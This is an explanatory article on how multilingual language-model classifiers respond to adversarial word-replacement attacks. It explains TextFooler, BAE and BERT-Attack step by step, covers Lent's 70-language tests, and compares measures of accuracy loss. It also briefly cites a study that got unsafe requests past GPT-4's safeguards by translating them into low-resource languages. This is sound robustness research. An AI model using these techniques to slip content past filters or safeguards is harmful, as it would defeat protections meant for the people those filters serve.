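# Cross-lingual robustness of language models to token replacement, and the measurement of fluency loss

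## Multilingual models, tokens and replaced words

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given part of a sentence, it estimates which words are likely to fill the rest. A multilingual model does this for many languages, often a hundred or more. Token replacement is a simple way to test such a model. A researcher replaces one or two words in a text and checks whether the model's answer changes. The answer often changes even when the meaning stays the same, and the size of the effect differs between languages. Some of that difference may come from the first step of processing, in which software cuts the text into pieces.

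### One vocabulary for many languages

Language models process text as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single byte, the unit in which computers store text (a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Chinese character usually three). A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers choose before they train the model. In a multilingual model, all the languages share that vocabulary. *Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025) reports vocabularies of 110,000 tokens for Google's mBERT and 250,000 for Facebook's XLM-R. Much of the evidence on individual languages comes from these two older models.

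Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a training text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, run it on the toy text `she_shakes_shoes`. The first merge joins "s" and "h", the second joins the underscore to "sh", and the third joins "e" and "s". These merges reduce the sixteen characters to nine tokens.

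The procedure counts pairs over the whole training text, and English usually makes up the largest part of it. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes how, because the vocabulary has a limited size, word pieces that help the best-represented languages are added first, often at the expense of pieces that less-represented languages need. A common English word therefore becomes one token, while an equally common Marathi word may stay split into several.

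The size of the difference depends on the tokenizer. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens in 2,009 sentences available in both English and Indian languages. With DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer, Marathi needed 3.00 times as many tokens as English, so a 20-token English sentence takes about 60 tokens in Marathi. The table applies their ratios to the same 20-token sentence.

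| Language (script) | GPT-4 tokenizer | DeepSeek-V3 tokenizer | GPT-4o tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 96 | 56 | 31 |
| Marathi (Devanagari) | 101 | 60 | 36 |
| Tamil (Tamil) | 153 | 61 | 40 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 39 | 39 | 36 |
| Odia (Odia) | 250 | 112 | 100 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 255 | 129 | 274 |

These tokenizers are still in use. Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4 models split plain text exactly as V3 did, and OpenAI's software assigns the GPT-4o tokenizer to GPT-5. Hindi and Marathi need far fewer tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer than with GPT-4's. Santali saw no such reduction, although it needs only about half as many tokens with DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer as with GPT-4's. Mizo needs nearly twice as many tokens as English, even though it also uses Latin letters.

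Unequal training text explains only part of this. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, covering 97 languages. Token counts for the same content varied widely even when the amount of training text and the vocabulary size were equal. One factor was that most tokenizers cannot merge across the spaces between words, and languages differ in how many spaces they use. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, came to a similar view after training tokenizers on parallel text in different scripts. Reading single bytes instead of using a learned vocabulary does not help either, since Burmese needs about 3.5 times as many bytes as English for the same content.

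Such counts can mislead in two ways. Researchers often report tokens per word, but how much a single word expresses varies between languages. Arnett and colleagues mention a single word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, therefore uses the measure only to compare tokenizers within one language. A low count can also result from a tokenizer failing to represent the text. Churchill and Skiena report that the tokenizer of T5, a Google model from 2019, needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and they suppose that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. However, their own breakdown lists just ten three-byte characters in that vocabulary. T5's tokenizer more likely turns whole stretches of Chinese into a single "unknown" token. If so, a researcher could replace one Chinese word with another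 without changing the model's input.

### Encoders and generative models

mBERT and XLM-R are masked language models. During training the software hides some of the words in a sentence, and the model learns to fill them in from the words on both sides. What comes out is an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers and does not write anything itself. To get answers from it, researchers fine-tune it: they add a small output layer and continue the training on examples that carry labels, such as sentences marked "health" or "sports". The result is an encoder classifier. It returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, so a researcher can see how far a replaced word moves the model towards a wrong answer, even when the answer holds.

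Fine-tuning in one language carries over to others. A developer can train the classifier on English labels alone and then run it on Hindi. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) found that this transfer doesn't depend on a shared vocabulary, as many researchers had thought. They trained two-language models with a joint vocabulary and with a separate one for each language, and the separate vocabularies did slightly better on a 15-language inference test (71.1% average accuracy against 70.4%). Vocabulary size made a bigger difference. In a model of 15 languages, a shared vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gave 70.5% and one of 32,000 gave 65.0%. The models are old and small by present standards, but the finding suggests that accuracy in a language suffers when too little of the vocabulary is available for it.

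A generative model, such as GPT-4 or its successors, produces text by predicting each token from the tokens before it. A user states the task in a prompt ("Is this sentence about health, sports or travel?") and the model writes a reply, without any extra training for the task. The effect of replacing a word is harder to score in a written reply. The wording may change while the chosen topic stays the same, or the reply may name a topic that was not on the list, so the researcher needs a rule for turning replies into labels. Lent tests only encoders, which are no longer the state of the art, but people who work on languages with little text still rely on them.

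### Resource levels and test sets

A language's resource level is a rough measure of how much text and how many language tools exist for it. A widely used scheme by Joshi and colleagues (2020) has six classes, from 0 to 5. Researchers commonly treat classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium and classes 4 and 5 as high. Other schemes have only two levels, so a language can be "medium" in one publication and "low" in another. Of the 70 languages in Lent's tests, 29 are low-resource, 33 medium and 8 high.

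Five datasets come up again and again in this field:

- FLORES-200 tests machine translation, with 3,001 English sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages.
- SIB-200, by Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIB-200*, tests whether a model can pick a sentence's topic out of seven, in 205 languages.
- Taxi1500, by Ma, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *Taxi1500*, tests the same skill on Bible verses, with six topics and more than 1,500 languages.
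- XNLI, by Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in 15 languages.
- XQuAD, by Artetxe and colleagues, tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a given paragraph, with English material translated into ten languages.

For SIB-200, Taxi1500 and XNLI, annotators labelled only the English text, and the researchers copied the labels to the other languages. This mostly works. When Conneau and colleagues asked two bilingual annotators to relabel samples from XNLI, they recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. But in one pair, the English word "upright", which followed from "standing", was translated into Chinese as "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. The topic labels in SIB-200 and Taxi1500 are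 less reliable. Annotators of each dataset reached an agreement score of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so the correct topic of a sentence is sometimes debatable even before any words are replaced.

SIB-200 also gives a first idea of how much accuracy on unedited text varies between languages and models. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on 701 labelled sentences per language and prompted the June 2023 version of GPT-4 without examples. XLM-R got 92.1% right in English and 75.9% on average over 21 language families; GPT-4 got 76.6% and 48.7%. The comparison favours XLM-R, which had labelled sentences to learn from, and that version of GPT-4 is several generations behind today's models. On the Nilotic languages of East Africa, GPT-4 scored 10.1%, worse than guessing among seven topics. A replacement test on those languages would have revealed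 little, because GPT-4's accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

### One word, two questions

A topic classification test might include the sentence "The hospital bought new beds for its patients", with the correct label "health". Replacing "bought" with a near-synonym is a label-preserving edit, because the sentence is still about health.

The next questions are whether the model's prediction changes and whether the text still reads as normal language. The two answers are independent, so there are four possible combinations. The predictions in the table are invented, as is the sentence.

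| "bought" becomes | Prediction | Reads normally? | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| "acquired" | stays "health" | yes | The model coped with an ordinary change of wording. |
| "procured" | flips to "politics" | yes | The model made a mistake that a reader would have no reason to expect. |
| "shopped" | stays "health" | no | The edit was clumsy, and the model tolerated it. |
| "purchase" | flips to "politics" | no | The cause is unclear: it may be the new word or the broken grammar. |

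Testers are looking for the cases in the second row. A tally of flipped predictions counts the cases in the fourth row together with these, which makes a model look worse at handling synonyms than it is. The tally will also distort comparisons between languages if clumsy edits are more common in some languages than in others, and there are good reasons to expect more of them where dictionaries and grammar tools are scarce.

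A small check by Lent gives an idea of how often this happens in practice. Lent showed native or highly proficient speakers 80 edited sentences in eight languages, all of which had flipped a classifier's prediction. The speakers found that 75 of them kept the right label. In one of the other five, "people" had become "tourists", which could move the sentence from science to travel. Only 29 of the 80 were both fluent and grammatical. Ten sentences per language are too few to rank the languages, but the results suggest that well under half of the flips in such an experiment belong in the second row. Speakers are hard to find for most languages, so researchers usually use perplexity instead, a score of how predictable a text is to a language model.

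The number of tokens changed by replacing one word can depend on the language. With an English-heavy tokenizer, swapping "bought" for "acquired" probably replaces one token with another, but the equivalent swap in Marathi may replace several.

### Why people run such tests

The most common motive is security. Someone who wants to get a fraudulent message past a filter can try synonyms until the filter misclassifies it, but the message will work only if its human target still finds it natural. Lent argues that defenders should look first at the languages where models are weakest because attackers will do the same, and there is some evidence that they do. Lent cites Nigatu and Raji (2024) on people who exploited models' poor performance in Amharic to spread harmful content, and Yong, Menghini and Bach (2024), who got unsafe requests past GPT-4's safeguards in 79% of cases by translating them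 into low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English. Translating a whole request changes much more than replacing a word does, so the 79% figure is weak evidence about word replacement.

Other tests involve no attacker and measure how a model behaves on the text people actually write, with typos, regional words and odd spellings that professionally translated test sentences mostly lack. A large share of Indian users, for example, type Hindi in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues found that Hindi written this way takes 0.40 times as many tokens as the Devanagari original with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 1.76 times as many with that of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages. The sentence is the same to a reader, but the model gets a very different input, so good results on Devanagari are weak grounds for trusting the model on Hindi in Latin letters.

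Replacement can also show what a model relies on. Conneau and colleagues found that in every language of XNLI, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the two strongest cues that a pair of sentences is a contradiction. A classifier could beat random guessing by spotting such words without comparing the sentences, though Conneau and colleagues see no reason to expect more than the 53% accuracy that earlier work on English reached with such cues. Accuracy on the original test does not show how many of a model's right answers come from these cues. A tester can find out by rewording the negation to remove the cue word but keep the contradiction. A classifier that had learned only the cue will then get the pair wrong.

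## What counts as a token replacement, and how one is made in many languages

A token replacement replaces one or a few words or tokens in a text with others and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers often write "token" when they mean a word. How many words count as "a few" depends on the length of the text. In Lent's tests, the software changed 14% of the words on average, or about three words in a 21-word sentence, the average length in the English part of SIB-200.

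Other kinds of edit also test how robust a model is to changed text. The table shows them applied to the hospital sentence from the previous section.

| Edit | Result | Token replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | The hospital acquired new beds for its patients. | Yes |
| Typing error | The hosptial bought new beds for its patients. | No, it changes letters inside a word |
| Insertion | The hospital recently bought new beds for its patients. | No, it adds a word |
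| Reordering | For its patients the hospital bought new beds. | No, it keeps the same words |
| Paraphrase | Patients at the hospital will sleep in newly purchased beds. | No, it rewrites the sentence |
| Different splitting | "hospital" enters the model as "hos" and "pital" | No, the text is unchanged |

Paraphrasing does not count as token replacement, because it changes so much at once that nobody can trace a wrong answer to a particular word. Lent also tried paraphrasing, using software to translate each text into Zulu and back. Splitting the same text into different tokens does not count either, because it does not edit the text, but a later section considers it as a possible reason why languages differ. Replacing a word with its equivalent in another language does count, and the results for this code-mixed text appear with those for fine-tuned classifiers.

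### Which word, and which answer

A tester can pick the word to replace at random or search for the word that most affects the output of the model under test (the "victim model"). Random replacement gives an idea of how a model performs under ordinary variation. Targeted replacement comes closer to a worst case, because the software tries many edits and keeps one that makes the model fail.

Replacing the most important words can do far more harm than replacing words picked at random. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked BERT, the English counterpart of mBERT, after fine-tuning it to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when the software replaced the most important words, but only to 68.3% when it picked the same share of words at random. The software still searched for the most damaging substitutes for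 the randomly picked words, so fully random replacement would presumably have done less harm.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller gap with a different method on MNLI, an English inference test. Accuracy fell to 7.9% when the software replaced the most important words first, to 20.2% when the order was random and to 27.2% when it replaced the least important words first. But the software also changed more words when it started with less important ones, up to 15.0% of the text instead of 8.8%, whereas Jin and colleagues held that share fixed. Neither experiment shows much about how often an everyday rewording would mislead the model.

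Most tests use label-preserving edits, which should leave the model's answer unchanged. A tester can also change the correct answer on purpose, for example by turning "The food was good" into "The food was bad", and a model that keeps its answer then fails the test. If software mistakenly picks "bad" as a synonym for "good" and nobody notices, the tester will record a correct new prediction as an error.

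Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. Jin and colleagues mention a sentence pair in which "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running". Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence removes the entailment, since the child may be a boy. The same swap would not change the label in a sentiment test.

Some cases are harder to settle, such as one that Li and colleagues list as a success. They changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", while the second sentence in the pair still claimed that all of them do. BERT switched from the official label, "contradiction", to "neutral". But neither "some" nor "many" strictly rules out "all". The official label depends on taking "some" to imply "not all", and a reader who takes the words literally would have chosen "neutral" for both versions.

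### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues called their method TextFooler. It is old by now and works only in English, but Lent's 70-language tests build on it. The attacker needs to see the probability that the victim model gives to each label, and nothing of the model's inner workings. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the words. The software deletes each word w from the text x in turn and measures how far the probability of the true label y falls. This is the word's importance, I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w). If the deletion makes the model switch to a wrong label z, the software adds the rise in that label's probability, P(z | x without w) − P(z | x). It then drops stop words, very common words such as "the", "when" and "none", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
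2. Fetch near-synonyms for the top word. The software looks them up in a set of word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. It takes up to 50 words whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, and 1 is the maximum.
3. Remove every candidate that is a different part of speech, such as an adjective in place of a noun.
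4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and run the victim model on it. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers, compares the new sentence with the old one. Candidates that change the sentence too much drop out.
5. If any candidates flip the prediction, keep the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the true label's probability most, and go on to the next word.

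The hospital sentence used earlier has the label "health". The classifier initially gives "health" a probability of 0.90 and "politics" 0.04 (the probabilities here are invented).

| Word deleted | P(health) | Prediction | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients | 0.40 | politics (0.45) | 0.50 + 0.41 = 0.91 |
| hospital | 0.48 | health | 0.42 |
| beds | 0.78 | health | 0.12 |
| bought | 0.84 | health | 0.06 |
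| new | 0.88 | health | 0.02 |

The software begins with "patients". The word's neighbours include "hospitalised", which the part-of-speech filter removes, and three nouns. None of the nouns changes the prediction, so the software keeps "clients", which weakens the prediction most, and moves on to "hospital".

| Word replaced | Candidate | P(health) | Prediction | Similarity to the original sentence |
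|---|---|---|---|---|
| patients | inpatients | 0.88 | health | 0.96 |
| patients | sufferers | 0.81 | health | 0.92 |
| patients | clients | 0.62 | health | 0.90 |
| hospital | clinic | 0.47 | health | 0.89 |
| hospital | infirmary | 0.38 | politics | 0.88 |
| hospital | institution | 0.21 | politics | 0.81 |

Both "infirmary" and "institution" flip the prediction. "Institution" misleads the classifier more, but "infirmary" is closer to the original, so the result is "The infirmary bought new beds for its clients." A reader would still label it as health. The slightly odd "clients" remains even though it did not flip the prediction by itself, and such replacements can accumulate in a longer text.

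Jin and colleagues had two native speakers label a shuffled mix of original and edited texts to check whether the edits changed the labels. The labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs from an inference test.

The filters let some bad edits through. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a synonym for a different sense of "show". In "A man with headphones is biking", "biking" became "motorcycle". "Faces are" became "face are", which a part-of-speech check cannot catch because "faces" and "face" are both nouns.

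### Letting a language model suggest the word

A synonym list offers the same replacements for a word in every sentence. For "The restaurant service was poor", it may offer "broke", which is a synonym of "poor" only when the subject is money. To avoid this, *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) takes its candidates from BERT. It hides the word and has BERT, which was trained to fill such gaps, suggest replacements that fit the context. *BAE* can also insert words, but this section covers only replacement.

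A word that fits the gap may have the wrong meaning. If "good" is hidden in "The food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad", since nothing else in the sentence indicates whether the food was good. BAE therefore needs filters too. It takes BERT's top 50 suggestions, drops those with a different part of speech from the original word, and requires a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.8 between the old and new text.

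BERT-Attack, the method of Li and colleagues, leaves the original word visible while BERT suggests replacements. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", the remaining words fit "dog" just as well, so leaving "cat" visible keeps the suggestions closer to the original meaning. It is also faster than hiding each word in turn, because one run of BERT produces suggestions for every position. For sentiment tests, Li and colleagues use a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms, which is another resource that many languages lack.

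When the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, BERT suggests replacements for each piece, and the software combines them and ranks the combinations by perplexity. With ten suggestions per piece, a three-piece word has 1,000 combinations and a five-piece word has 100,000. This rarely matters in English, where most common words are a single token, but the search takes much more computation in a language whose words usually consist of several pieces. Skipping those words, as Li and colleagues did in one comparison, would leave few words to replace in such a language.

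Garg and Ramakrishnan compared BAE with TextFooler on BERT classifiers. On three English sentiment datasets, annotators identified the correct sentiment in 84% to 85% of the texts edited by BAE, 79% to 83% of those edited by TextFooler and 90% to 96% of the originals. On two of these datasets, BAE's sentences scored about 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.2 and 3.4 for TextFooler's and about 4.3 for the originals. Using context therefore helps, but some edits still change or blur the sentiment. BERT-Attack did worse on inference, where people labelled 90% of the original MNLI pairs correctly but only 70% of the edited ones. A good part of its apparent successes there may therefore not be mistakes by the model.

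Multilingual versions of this approach, mBAE and mCLARE, appear again in the section on perplexity. All such methods depend on a masked language model that is good enough in the language to produce sensible replacements.

### What is missing outside English

TextFooler relies on a stop-word list, a part-of-speech tagger, synonym embeddings and a sentence encoder, and most languages do not have all of these. Lent found ready-made taggers for only 45 of the 70 languages in one widely used toolkit. The multilingual version of TextFooler uses only what is available for all 70:

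| Step | English TextFooler | Lent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Very common words | skips them | ranks every word |
| Source of candidates | embeddings made for finding synonyms | FastText, general embeddings for 157 languages |
| Number of neighbours | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum cosine similarity | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Part of speech | must match | no check |
| Similarity of whole sentences | must pass a threshold | no check |
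| Final choice | the most similar edit that flips the prediction | the first edit that flips it |

The new source of candidates probably matters more than the lower threshold. FastText places words that appear in similar contexts close together, such as "good" and "bad" or "people" and "tourists". It also builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences, so misspellings and other forms of the same word are often among its nearest neighbours. The two thresholds, 0.6 and 0.7, apply to different embeddings, so they aren't directly comparable.

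Dropping the sentence check makes the attack stronger. When Jin and colleagues removed it from the English version, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and the edited texts were less similar to the originals. In one example, "diction" replaced "expressive" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive". Lent left out the same checks in every language, so Lent's success rates, including those for English, are likely to be higher than TextFooler would have achieved with all its checks. Using the same method throughout also means that differences between the languages don't come from some of them having better filters.

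Even a correct synonym can make a sentence ungrammatical in a language with more inflection than English. In German, the hospital sentence begins "Das Krankenhaus kaufte neue Betten". "Klinik" is a good substitute for "Krankenhaus", but it is feminine, so "das" must become "die", and the word for "its" later in the sentence must change too. Token replacement changes only the noun, which produces "Das Klinik". A part-of-speech tagger would not detect the error, since both words are nouns. The software would need data on the gender, number and case of each candidate, and would then have to either find one that matches or adjust the words around it. Lent shows an example from Danish in which the synonym has the wrong inflection.

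Some of the missing tools do exist for individual languages. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers for Bangla, one of Lent's 70 languages, and used the multilingual sentence encoder LaBSE to reject edits whose similarity to the original was below 0.7. They concede that LaBSE can overestimate the similarity of very short Bangla sentences, and no human readers checked the labels.

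### What speakers made of the edits

Lent had speakers of English, Chinese, Hindi, Hungarian, Bengali, Danish, Haitian Creole and Norwegian judge ten edited sentences per language. They judged that 75 of the 80 sentences (93.75%) kept their label and that 29 (36.25%) were both fluent and grammatical. Of the other 51, 25 were only awkward, 13 were only ungrammatical and 13 were both.

The speakers also recorded what kind of change they saw in each sentence. They found only synonyms in 29 sentences, only typing errors in 20, both in 5, and other changes in 26, such as wrong case endings, stray symbols and antonyms. Although the method was meant to replace words, the changes in a quarter of the sentences looked like typing errors to readers, as one would expect from embeddings that place misspellings next to the correct word.

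The 93.75% figure is less reliable than it looks because of how Lent worded the question. Lent asked speakers whether the changes could lead "a reasonably-trained classifier" away from the true topic. Every one of these edits had already misled a classifier, so on a literal reading the answer might have been yes each time. The speakers evidently took the question to be about the topic itself, and Lent encouraged this by telling them to answer "no" if the general topic was unchanged and the edits were not too severe. They could also see the original sentence and its label, with the changed words highlighted. The annotators in the studies by Jin, Li and Garg and their colleagues had a harder test, because they had to work out the label from a shuffled mix of texts.

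*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites a far worse result for English. The team behind AdvGLUE, a collection of edited test examples, applied 14 automatic attacks and found that around 90% of the results either changed the meaning or left the annotators in disagreement. Much of the contrast with Lent's figure probably comes from the different standards used. Lent's figure relied on one speaker per language, so annotators could not disagree, and a topic such as sport survives edits that would break an entailment.

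Replacing "people" with "tourists" shows that even a topic label may not fit after a replacement. The speaker thought that the new sentence could belong under both science and travel, but SIB-200 allows only one label per sentence. A tester who keeps the old label, "science", will count a prediction of "travel" as an error, while one who accepts either label will not. It may be best to leave such a sentence out, because the replacement changed its subject as much as its wording. FastText will keep producing replacements like this because the two words appear in similar contexts.

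Such cases have a limited effect on Lent's results. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially correct predictions that the edit makes wrong. If 5 in 80 of the successes are invalid, a rate of 50% drops to about 47%. If only fluent and grammatical edits count, the same 50% drops to about 18%. The 18% figure is probably too low, because the software stops at the first edit that works and might have found a fluent and grammatical one if required to.

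Eighty pairs are enough for a rough overall estimate. If they were a random sample, the true share of label-preserving edits would probably lie between 86% and 97%, and the share of fluent and grammatical ones between 27% and 47%. The real uncertainty is greater, because a single speaker judged all ten pairs in each language and may have been lenient or strict. Ten pairs are too few to establish much about a single language, since even ten out of ten would be compatible with a true share of 69%.

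Twenty pairs represent all 29 low-resource languages, where one would expect the most trouble. Half of those pairs are Norwegian, which is hardly typical of low-resource languages. Lent's tests include a single-language model trained on 1,000 megabytes of Norwegian, while none trained on that much text exists for Haitian Creole. Lent had no edits from Taxi1500 checked, because Bible verses are often archaic and not equally familiar in all cultures, so the quality of the edits in that half of the experiment is unknown.

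### Attacks built for one language or script

Researchers who work on one language can use resources that are unavailable to a 70-language method. Alshahrani and colleagues (2024) took Arabic synonyms from AraBERT, a masked language model trained only on Arabic, according to Lent. Some attacks for Chinese use OpenHowNet, a database of word meanings.

Chinese writing also allows replacements with no close equivalent in English. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that replace a word with another that sounds the same, with its traditional characters, or with Pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. Each attack changes the tokens the model receives, but a Chinese reader can usually still recognise the intended word. Such replacements can be hard to distinguish from typing errors, because someone who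 types Chinese by sound may well select the wrong character and produce a different, correctly written word. An English typing error such as "hosptial", by contrast, is not a word. Deleting or swapping characters at random, a common way of imitating English typing errors, can change the meaning in Chinese. In Arabic, according to Lent, natural errors more often involve the diacritics (small marks added to letters), and removing the first or last letter of a word can produce an impossible combination.

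In Tibetan, a word has one or more syllables, separated by a small mark called a tsheg, but no mark shows where a word ends. Cao and colleagues' attack, TSAttacker, therefore replaces syllables instead of words. They also take candidates from FastText, after removing entries such as "MP3" and "PNG", which left 7,652 syllables. Lent did not report similar cleaning, and a lack of it may explain some of the stray symbols the speakers noticed. TSAttacker's minimum similarity is about 0.71, stricter than Lent's 0.6.

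TSAttacker also works in a different order from TextFooler. It finds the most damaging substitute for every syllable before it changes anything. It then scores each syllable by combining how much hiding it lowers the true label's probability with how much the substitute lowers it, and starts replacing with the highest-scoring syllable. News titles averaging 16 syllables needed fewer than two changes on average. This small number is weak evidence for the quality that Cao and colleagues infer from it, because exchanging one syllable can turn a word into a different word or into nonsense, and they had no readers check the results.

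Their later work on Tibetan adds two more sources of candidates and has people check the results. One attack, TSTricker, uses masked language models that work with syllables or whole words. Another, TSCheater, looks up syllables that look alike, since many Tibetan letters are easy to confuse. After discarding texts in which more than about a tenth had changed, Cao and colleagues asked three annotators to rate each remaining text from 1 to 5 and kept it only if all three gave at least a 4. As with AdvGLUE, most automatic edits turned out to be invalid or ambiguous. However, a text can get a 5 because a reader doesn't notice any change in its appearance after five seconds, so a lookalike syllable that makes no sense might pass.

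The Bangla experiments of Ahmed and colleagues show that testing with a single attack can make a language's models look more robust than they are. Their own word-swap attack hides one word and replaces it with one suggested by XLM-R. It succeeded in 0.2% of cases against classifiers they had retrained on edited examples, compared with 32.1% for TextFooler and 54.2% for BAE. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low rate to XLM-R's suggestions and recommend a model trained on Bangla. Another reason may be that each attempt in their published pseudocode changes only one word of the original sentence, whereas TextFooler and BAE keep adding changes until the prediction flips.

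## Accuracy loss in fine-tuned classifiers

A tester edits a set of sentences, runs the classifier on the original and edited versions, and compares the two accuracies. Several metrics can summarize this comparison as a single number, and they can rank the same languages differently.

### Four measures of the loss

Let C be the clean accuracy (the share of unedited examples the model gets right), E the accuracy on the edited examples, and G the accuracy of guessing.

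- The drop in points is C − E.
- The relative drop is (C − E) / C.
- The loss of above-chance accuracy is (C − E) / (C − G). It ignores the right answers that a guesser would also get.
- The attack success rate is the share of initially right answers that the edits make wrong.

The table applies them to two invented languages, with 1,000 examples each and three equally common labels, so that G is 33.3%.

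| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy after the edits | 72% | 40% |
| Right answers that became wrong | 200 | 150 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 20 | 50 |
| Drop in points | 18 | 10 |
| Relative drop | 20% | 20% |
| Loss of above-chance accuracy | 32% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 22% | 30% |

Language A loses more accuracy points, the relative drops are equal, and language B does worse on the other two measures. B's classifier was only 16.7 points better than guessing before the edits, which removed 10 of those points. The loss in points is useful to someone running the classifier in language A because it gives the number of extra mistakes to expect. The above-chance loss is usually more informative for comparing languages.

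The success rate exceeds the relative drop in this example because some edits turned a wrong answer into a right one, which random edits can do by accident. If a tester attacks only the examples that the model got right, the two measures are equal.

A high success rate can also indicate a poor classifier. If a model guesses at random among three labels, and guesses again after each edit, about two thirds of its right answers will become wrong. The success rate is then 67%, although the model's accuracy has not changed. The above-chance measure can give a loss of more than 100%, because a targeted attack can push accuracy below the level of guessing.

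### Success rates in 70 languages

Lent's July 2025 tests used attack success rates. Lent fine-tuned a separate classifier for each language on labelled examples in that language (701 in SIB-200 and 860 in Taxi1500). Across eight models, two datasets and three random seeds, Lent trained more than 3,000 classifiers.

Four of the models are multilingual: mBERT, two sizes of XLM-R, and Glot500, which covers 511 languages. They have between 197 and 560 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The other four are Goldfish models, each trained on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. The two smaller ones have 39 million parameters and the two larger ones 125 million. Lent groups the Goldfish models with the encoders, although they share the design of GPT-2, an early generative model.

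The software attacked only examples that the classifier had classified correctly, an average of 134 for each language and model. With that many examples, a success rate of 0.40 for a single language has a margin of error of about 0.08.

The main comparison uses only the 45 of the 70 languages that all eight models cover (8 low-resource, 30 medium-resource and 7 high-resource). The table gives the average success rates, where lower is better for the model.

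| Model | SIB-200: low | medium | high | Taxi1500: low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Goldfish, 10 MB | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Goldfish, 100 MB | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Goldfish, 1,000 MB | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| mBERT | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
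| XLM-R base | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| XLM-R large | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Glot500 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The low-resource group is unusual because it excludes the languages with the least text. A language qualifies only if a 1,000-megabyte Goldfish model exists for it. The eight entries are Gujarati, Kannada, Kyrgyz, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and two for Norwegian. The two Norwegian entries share a test set, so the group covers seven languages, five of them Indian.

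The attack used the same settings in every language, but its edits were probably not equally strong. FastText, the source of the replacement words, is likely to be worse for languages with little text. Chinese and Japanese, two of the seven high-resource languages, do not put spaces between words, and Lent does not explain how the software divided their text into words. If it divided the text badly, it would have found few words to replace, and the high-resource average would look better than it should. The attack worked at least sometimes in Chinese, since Lent had ten successful edits to show to a speaker. Lent gives the share of changed words only as an average over all languages, so readers cannot check whether the attack replaced more words in some languages than in others.

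### Why the expected order appears on one dataset

On SIB-200, the success rate for XLM-R large falls from 0.39 to 0.34 to 0.26 as the resource level rises, as one would expect. On Taxi1500, the corresponding rates are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.58. Lent does not discuss this difference.

The choice of measure does not explain this result. XLM-R large had almost the same clean accuracy at every resource level (88% to 89% on SIB-200 and 70% to 71% on Taxi1500), so converting the losses into percentage points does not change their order. The losses are roughly 34, 30 and 23 points on SIB-200 and 41, 45 and 41 points on Taxi1500.

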